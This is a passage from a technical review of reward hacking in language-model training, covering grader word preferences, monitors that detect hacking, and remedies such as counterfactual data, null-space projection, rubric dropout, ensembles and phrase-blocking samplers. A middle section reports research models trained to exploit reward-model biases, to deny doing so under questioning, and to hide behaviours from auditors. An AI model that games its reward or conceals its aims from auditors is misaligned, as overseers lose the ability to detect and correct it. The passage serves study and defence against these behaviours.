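The table compares its best version with a simpler monitor that examines each step in isolation:

| Planted preference | Known onset (range) | Agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
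| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

The agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of the format run, where the onset was hard to date. Four of its six estimates fell within the known range, and the other two missed it by five and six steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, also detected hacking in every run, but its average error was between 33 and 70 steps, depending on which model it used.

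The simple monitor missed half the runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. The misses are understandable, because a closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" looks normal in any one answer. It becomes suspicious only when it goes from appearing occasionally to appearing in almost every answer.

All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Two other CHERRL runs, in which the planted preference never took hold, would make a good test of this. The planted bonus was also unusually large, and a slight natural preference would leave much fainter traces in the logs.

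#### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning signal, the self-internalization gap, that relies only on the policy's own probabilities. Their exploitation rate, by contrast, requires verdicts from three expensive judges at every checkpoint.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate the probability that the same policy gives those answers with the rubric and without it:

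gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with the rubric

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.55 without the rubric and −0.40 with it. The gap is −0.15, so removing the rubric makes each token about 14% less probable on average. If training teaches the policy to do what the rubric asks without seeing it, the gap moves toward zero. If the policy is mostly learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, there is no reason for the gap to keep shrinking.

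In four training runs, the correlation between the gap and the reference panel's scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both rise during training often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap and the panel's scores peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. With the weak judge, both peaked partway through training, while the judge's own scores kept rising until the end or nearly the end. A developer who stopped when the gap peaked would have been much closer to the panel's peak than one who relied on the judge's scores, though 100 steps is a wide margin in a run of several hundred.

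The gap doesn't show which word or trick is responsible, and it doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though the panel usually preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric. If a rubric doesn't mention stock phrases, a policy could fill its answers with them while the gap continues to close.

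### Auditing a model that hides its habits

These methods assume that the model isn't trying to conceal anything. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the opposite case with an auditing game, in which four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later built a public version of this model from Llama 3.3 70B, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

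The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that described 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models favor things like chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places, a country's population in parentheses, movie recommendations and encouragement to vote. The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to reinforce answers that exploited many of the biases. Finally, they trained the model to deny, when questioned, that it was trying to exploit them.

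The DPO data excluded five of the biases. The model had been trained on text about these five but never rewarded for exploiting them, yet it exploited them more often after DPO too. This is a problem for anyone who relies on training logs, because comparing scores can't trace a habit to a reward the model never received.

Questioning the model was also ineffective. Before the final round, an automated interrogator could get it to explain its objective. Afterward, it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator had descriptions of the biases. The researchers also tried indirect methods, having the model write the user's side of a conversation or complete a third-person description of an assistant. These had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, from the model in the original game, but they almost never worked on the replica.

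Looking inside the network was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama and found a feature that activated when the model added needless decimals, recommended a movie or urged people to vote. It also activated on chemistry and machine-learning text, so its meaning wasn't obvious. The researchers already knew about the biases and weren't sure that finding the feature would have helped an audit team.

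The habits were still visible in the model's answers. When asked about its hidden goal, the model once mentioned that July has "31.0 days." Comparing its answers with the original Llama's could reveal such decimals without relying on the model's own account of them. The comparison would need to cover many kinds of tasks, because a habit of adding chocolate to recipes would be hard to detect in a sample with few recipes. Finding the separate habits also wouldn't show that they share a cause.

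Audits of this kind are becoming easier to repeat. Anthropic's *AuditBench* provides 56 models, each trained to exhibit one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it when asked.

### Common words, stock sentences and false alarms

People notice the word "goblin" in a bug report because it is out of place. Few readers would complain that a model writes "these" too often, even though "these" had the highest LAS of any word in the six-model study. A search that begins with complaints will therefore tend to find comic and unusual words.

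Automatic counts can find common words but may misidentify the habit behind them. In the sentence "These findings highlight a potential target for further research," every word except "target" is among the 20 with the highest TPS. The ranking can't show whether later training made the models favor eight separate words or a few stock sentences for the end of an abstract. Counting phrases and sentence patterns would help distinguish the two cases.

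Habits of argument are harder to count. People often complain about sentences that reject a claim nobody made in order to introduce another. Wu and colleagues cite a user of the Chinese site Weibo who pointed out that people write such contrasts too and recommended judging whole passages. A program can find the grammatical form, but someone has to judge whether the contrast is useful. Feature discovery has an advantage here because it can pick up patterns that don't require any particular word, such as making every answer depend on the user's circumstances.

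Searching more widely also produces more false alarms. If a researcher tests 10,000 words that a model uses at the normal rate, about 500 will appear overused or underused at the usual threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, which Movva's team used to check their feature descriptions, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes about 0.0016 for 32 features and 0.000005 for 10,000 words.

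Such a strict threshold makes real habits harder to detect. Suppose the share of answers containing a word doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. A researcher needs about 23,500 answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% threshold. Correcting for 10,000 words raises the number to about 87,500.

Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate words in one sample and testing them in another. Only about 25 of the 500 false alarms would pass a second test at the 5% level, and correcting for the number of words on the shortlist would remove nearly all of those. "Radar" could still remain on the list if the new sample had the same mix of topics, because its higher frequency is real, even though it comes from the topics rather than a habit.

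With enough text, the shortlist can become long. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that Llama used significantly more often after its later training. Testing each word with 100 counterfactual pairs would require 162,800 scores from the grader, which is feasible for a developer who has the reward model. Outsiders can't run that test on graders that companies keep private.

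## Correcting the grader, the training and the finished model

A developer who finds that a grader rewards a word can change the preference data, the grader, the training run or the finished model. Changing the data or the grader can remove the cause, but the developer then has to train the model again to benefit. Blocking the word in the finished model takes effect immediately, but the same grader will reward the word again in the next training run.

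### Changing the preference data

Juzek and Ward suggested recruiting a wider range of raters or rebalancing their choices afterward. A wider pool helps only if the new raters have different tastes. If half the comparisons come from people who choose the text with "nuanced" 55% of the time, and half from people who choose it 47% of the time, the combined rate is 51%. The rate stays at 55% if both groups choose it 55% of the time.

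Rebalancing uses the comparisons a developer already has. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, giving each win for jargon a weight of 0.84 would lower jargon's share of wins from 54.4% to 50%. But if the answers with jargon won because they were more accurate, rebalancing would also reduce the weight of evidence that raters want accuracy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which only the rejected answer has the unwanted feature, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it. For jargon, each new pair contains a better answer in plain language and a worse answer rewritten with jargon. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs along with ordinary comparisons, which kept the data from becoming too unusual.

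Average miscalibration, the rate at which the reward models disagreed with people, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference in skew between the reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. These averages combine large gains with some losses:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
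| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The losses came from overcorrection. The original reward models chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, so they had no excess preference to remove.

Relatively few extra pairs are enough to overcorrect. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ in jargon and the answer with jargon wins 544 of them. Adding 88 pairs in which it loses produces an even split. Adding 500 lowers its win rate to 36%, and a reward model that learned exactly that rate would replace a bonus of 0.18 points with a penalty of 0.56. People rejected the version with jargon in most counterfactual pairs, so an even split isn't always the right target.

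To correct a grader's preference for a single word, developers could pair two copies of the same answer that differ only in that word. These pairs would be cleaner than the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues added, in which the losing answer was already worse before GPT-4o rewrote it, so its loss isn't due to the feature alone. The corrected reward models did about as well as before on RewardBench, but the researchers didn't train a policy against them, so their results don't show how much less jargon a finished model would use.

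### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Their method assumes that the network represents a feature such as length as a direction in its internal state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the score. To find the direction, they average the states for texts with the feature and for texts without it, and then subtract:

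p = (mean state with the feature − mean state without it) / length of that difference

They then remove the part of each new state h that lies along p:

h_new = h − α × (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far the state extends in that direction, and α sets how much of it to remove. This operation is called null-space projection.

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If h is (3, 4), p is (1, 0) and α is 1, then p · h is 3 and the new state is (0, 4). If the score is 0.2 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second, it falls from 2.6 to 2.0. An answer whose state was (0, 4) from the start also scores 2.0, so the feature no longer affects the score.

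Fein and colleagues found the direction for hedging by comparing answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with the same answers stated directly. Before the correction, adding the hedge to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction significantly reduced this drop in all five models.

The correction for length also worked on new questions. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each math problem, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

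On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, mean accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction. Fein and colleagues' statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more. That is a loose standard, because only about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

Projection also suits reward models that developers have overcorrected. An older model in the study favored long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent this, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the direction moves the effect of length toward zero, whether the model favors long answers or short ones.

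Removing too much can destroy useful information. One test measured whether reward models favored confident wording when an answer was correct. The correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α at 1, then fell to 0.01 with α at 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 with α at only 1. Developers therefore have to tune α for each reward model.

The method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't make the reward models agree less with mistaken users without also making them agree less with users who were right or causing other problems. They think a preference for the style of particular language models would also be hard to correct this way, because style and content are closely linked.

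A single word may be more like hedging than a whole style, but Fein and colleagues didn't test single words. The direction for "nuanced" might also carry legitimate information, such as whether an answer discusses exceptions. A developer could check this by comparing the corrected model's scores with human judgments on answers that need to discuss exceptions.

### Making rubrics harder to exploit

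Developers who rent an LLM judge from another company usually can't edit its internal state, but they can change the rubric it applies.

#### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step:

reward = weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets / weight of all kept criteria

With ten criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, five count toward the reward. All rollouts for a prompt in the same step use the same five, because GRPO compares those rollouts with one another. The judge still grades all ten criteria in one call, so the method needs no extra compute.

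The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training scores. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, supplied reference scores on separate benchmarks. These are the average reference scores for the largest model late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
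|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with about half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8. Stopping at the peak, if a developer could recognize it, would help far more than using dropout and continuing to train.

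Results varied with the share of criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none, and giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts did worse still.

The method works less well when a rubric's criteria overlap. If three criteria require nearly the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raises that figure to 50%. Dropping blocks gave better reference scores than dropping criteria independently in both subjects and at every model size.

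To explain why dropout might help, the researchers calculate how much noise it adds to an answer's advantage, before GRPO rescales it:

variance of the noise = f × (1 − f) × sum of (each criterion's contribution)²

Here f is the dropout rate. Suppose two answers each score 1 point above their group's average. One gets the whole point from a single criterion, and the other gets a quarter of a point from each of four. At a dropout rate of 50%, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce a broad improvement more reliably than a trick aimed at one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

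The same formula suggests that dropout gives little protection against a word that sways the judge on every criterion, because such a word looks like a broad improvement. The claims of compliance in Meta's experiment, for example, would have kept earning credit whichever criteria remained.

#### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, a system that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduced, looks for gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. It repeats four steps:

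1. An attacker model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious flaw.
2. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the flaw substantially lowers its quality.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses credit and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

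For example, a rubric that requires only the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia. The repaired rubric also requires the right continent. The system runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without a revision.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested how often the rubrics picked the better of two answers. Averaged over nine sets of questions, accuracy was 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote directly, 73.97% for the best earlier method and 77.09% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.69%. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, up from 4.36.

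The researchers also trained three small policies against the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that controlled for length or style. The improvement is therefore less likely to come just from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

This process would probably catch an answer that overuses "empower," but it checks one answer at a time, so it might miss a word that becomes a nuisance only when it recurs across many answers. A single unnecessary "nuanced" is seldom a serious flaw. The judge that confirms the flaws may also share the training judge's preference for certain words. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this judge's errors can carry over into the rubric, and that generating each rubric takes many model calls.

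### Limiting the optimization

A developer who doesn't know which words a grader favors can still limit how strongly training responds to its scores.

#### KL penalties and early stopping

A stronger KL penalty reduces the effect of every bonus. Under the formula for the best policy, a bonus of 0.096 points multiplies a word's odds by about 15,000 when β is 0.01, but by only 2.6 when β is 0.1.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made this change in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* while training Gemma 2 2B. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores, but DeepSeek-V3, used as a separate judge, chose the policy's answers more often. Capping the reward had a similar effect.

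A stronger penalty also holds back useful changes, and it doesn't make the reward model any more accurate, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Helping or Herding?*

Early stopping requires a reference score, because the training score doesn't show when to stop. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the reference score peaked around step 240, while the training judge's scores on the same benchmark kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the later decline but wouldn't have undone any earlier drift in vocabulary.

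#### Bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues also propose a reward that levels off as the score rises:

reward = sigmoid(score of the answer − score of a reference answer)

Preference as Reward sets the reward to the probability, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model prefers the policy's answer to the reference answer. When the two answers have equal scores, adding 0.096 points to the policy's score raises the reward by about 0.024. When the policy's answer already leads by 4 points, the same bonus raises it by less than 0.002.

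They compared it with other methods after one pass through the training data. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred each policy's answers to those of the SFT model, after a correction for length:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0% |
| Score from a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
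| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Clipping also limits the reward, so a limit alone isn't enough. The run with the original score collapsed, and its answers were more than twice as long as the SFT model's. The comparison therefore shows which methods can prevent such a collapse, but gives little evidence of whether they would correct a mild verbal habit in an otherwise good model.

The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because much of the benefit comes from stabilizing the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. For word bonuses, GRPO's normalization may also undo the sigmoid's effect. If all the rollouts in a group have similar scores, the sigmoid shrinks the differences between them by about the same factor, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that factor. A rollout with the favored word then gets almost the same advantage as it would without the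 sigmoid.

### Ensembles and shared preferences

An ensemble combines several graders, usually by averaging their scores. If one of five graders gives a word a bonus of 0.1 points and the others are neutral, the average bonus is 0.02. If all five give the bonus, the average is still 0.1.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested reward models built on T5, a language model from Google. They pretrained T5 five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data. They then used the reward models, singly and in ensembles, to choose among a policy's summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored the choices made with single reward models higher than the SFT model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for ensembles whose members did not.

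Using more varied reward models didn't prevent every habit. After researchers trained an assistant against an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining runs, about half of its answers contained lists. Three of the five models had the same effect when used alone. The reward models favored lists even though the raters' choices showed no such tendency. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data contained lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers.

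#### How much averaging can remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show the limit of averaging. If J graders have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1) × ρ / J)

Averaging the scores of five graders with independent errors cuts the error variance to 20% of a single grader's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more graders can't bring it below 50%. If the correlation is 1, averaging has no effect.

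They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the graders share. Suppose every grader gives answers containing the word "nuanced" an extra 0.1 points. The scores would be the same if those answers really were 0.1 points better. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as human judgments of counterfactual pairs.

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of graders on grade-school math, using them to choose among 32 answers to each question. Using five graders raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single grader (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. Choosing was unusually hard in this test because only about 3% of the model's answers were correct.

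#### How much judges have in common

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap among nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

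Even an unlimited number of equally similar judges would provide the equivalent of only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Human annotators provided the equivalent of 5.79, so their errors overlapped much less. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

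These tasks have an accepted answer, and the overlap between judges might be larger or smaller for word preferences. But the overlap makes it risky to assume that judges from different companies will cancel out one another's preferences.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking when their members are unbiased, but warns that reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may share the same flawed preferences. Using different base models in an ensemble should weaken preferences that come from pretraining, such as Gemma's for "love" and Llama's for "freedom," but would do little about a preference that every member learned from the same raters.

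### Suppressing words in the finished model

#### Instructions

OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins took effect without retraining, but instructions that name a forbidden word can fail. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes prompts that ask for the capital of France without using the word "Paris." Models often answer "Paris" anyway, and the instruction sometimes raises the word's probability. The paper introduces a set of 2,500 prompts for studying such failures.

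In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models to avoid a concept, then inserted other text before measuring the instruction's effect. The forbidden concept became more accessible right after the instruction, and this rebound grew when the inserted text was longer or more meaningful. They traced part of the effect to a few components in the middle of the network that amplified the forbidden word after earlier layers had suppressed it. A long conversation after a system prompt could create similar conditions.

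"Paris" is an especially hard word to avoid because it is the correct answer. A model can nearly always replace a goblin metaphor with a plain description, so a ban on goblins should be easier to follow. Developers can also discourage goblins without naming them, for example by instructing the model to describe software faults in literal terms.

#### Blocking words as the model writes

A program can also block words directly. The simplest method gives a token almost no chance of being chosen, but tokens are often only parts of words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic," which a model might split into "cat" and "atonic." Blocking the first token would also block "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. When the researchers applied this method to 8,000 words and phrases, writing quality fell from about 68 to 28 out of 100.

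Their Antislop Sampler waits until the whole phrase appears, returns to where it began, lowers the probability of its first token and chooses again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0 to 1. At 0.2, the probability falls to a hundredth of what it was. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestries, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99% and "Mural" 0.05%. After the reduction, "Tapestry" has 0.99%, still about 20 times as much as "Mural," so the sampler still allows it. A setting like this could allow mentions of frogs in an answer about pond life while discouraging them elsewhere.

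At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase without lowering writing quality. It can also block sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y." However, backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 phrases on the list and by 96% with 8,000. Banning a few creature words would slow generation much less.

#### Fine-tuning against phrases

To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues used the sampler's corrections as training data. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), trains only on the token where an unwanted phrase would start. If a story reads "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model is about to continue with "Elara," the training example rejects "Elara" and favors several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya." For each alternative, the main part of the loss is:

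loss = w × ln(1 + e^(m − lead))

The lead is the alternative token's logit minus the rejected token's. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts it into a probability. The weight w falls to zero once the lead reaches the margin m. With a margin of 2, training stops favoring "Nadia" over "Elara" once "Nadia" is about 7 times as likely. Two other terms penalize changes to the logits, with a stricter penalty for tokens that aren't involved. When the researchers removed the cutoff at the margin, writing quality fell from 67.8 to 19.6.

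They compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on Gemma 3 12B:

| Method and list size | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |

FTPO suppressed more of the phrases and did less damage. On Llama 3.3 70B, it achieved a reduction of only 66% because the researchers had to restrict training to the output layer to keep the model from becoming repetitive. GPT-5 graded the writing quality, so its preferences could have affected the scores. Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with human raters.

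#### Why another word can take its place

Blocking a word moves its probability to the alternatives. Suppose a model is about to name the cause of a software fault and gives "goblin" a probability of 40%, "gremlin" 30%, "bug" 20% and "error" 10%. If a program blocks "goblin" and rescales the rest, "gremlin" rises to 50%, so the model uses the other creature word more often. Paech and colleagues cite earlier research in which models produced a different spelling or a related form of a banned word.

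The word can also return if training continues against the same grader. Under the formula for the best policy, suppressing a word lowers its starting odds but doesn't change the factor by which a bonus multiplies them. With a bonus of 0.096 points and β at 0.02, a word that starts in 0.1% of answers reaches 10.9%. If fine-tuning first cuts its rate to 0.01%, the same training still raises it to 1.2%.

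If a grader rewards playfulness in general, suppressing one word can leave the model with a new habit. Once "goblin" is suppressed, training will favor whatever other playful word the model already uses. Developers who suppress a word therefore need to compare the model's whole vocabulary before and after, or they may conclude that the fix worked when a substitute is becoming more common.

### Known and unknown words

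Most of the precise remedies require a developer to know what to remove:

| Remedy | Must the developer know the word? | What it can miss or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | Yes | Can turn a bonus into a penalty |
| Null-space projection | Yes | Can remove useful information |
| Blocking or fine-tuning | Yes | Leaves the grader unchanged |
| Wider pool of raters | No | Tastes that all the raters share |
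| Rubric dropout | No | Words that sway every criterion |
| Rubric repair | No | Habits that are harmless in any one answer |
| Stronger KL penalty | No | Holds back improvements too |
| Ensemble | No | Preferences that all the graders share |

Once a developer knows which word a model overuses, they should first test the grader on counterfactual pairs. If the grader scores the version with the word higher and people don't, new training pairs or projection can address the cause, and repeating the test will show whether the correction went too far. If the grader is neutral, the habit may come from SFT examples, and correcting the grader would achieve nothing. Blocking the word is still useful when there is no time to retrain before launch, as with GPT-5.5.

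Developers can't run this kind of test on a word they don't know the grader favors. A stronger penalty or a mixed ensemble can reduce many small preferences at once, but the developer can't tell which ones remain. The most useful step may be to search for overused words at several points in training. The developer can then run the more precise test on each word the search finds, while the penalty or ensemble slows the growth in use of those it misses.
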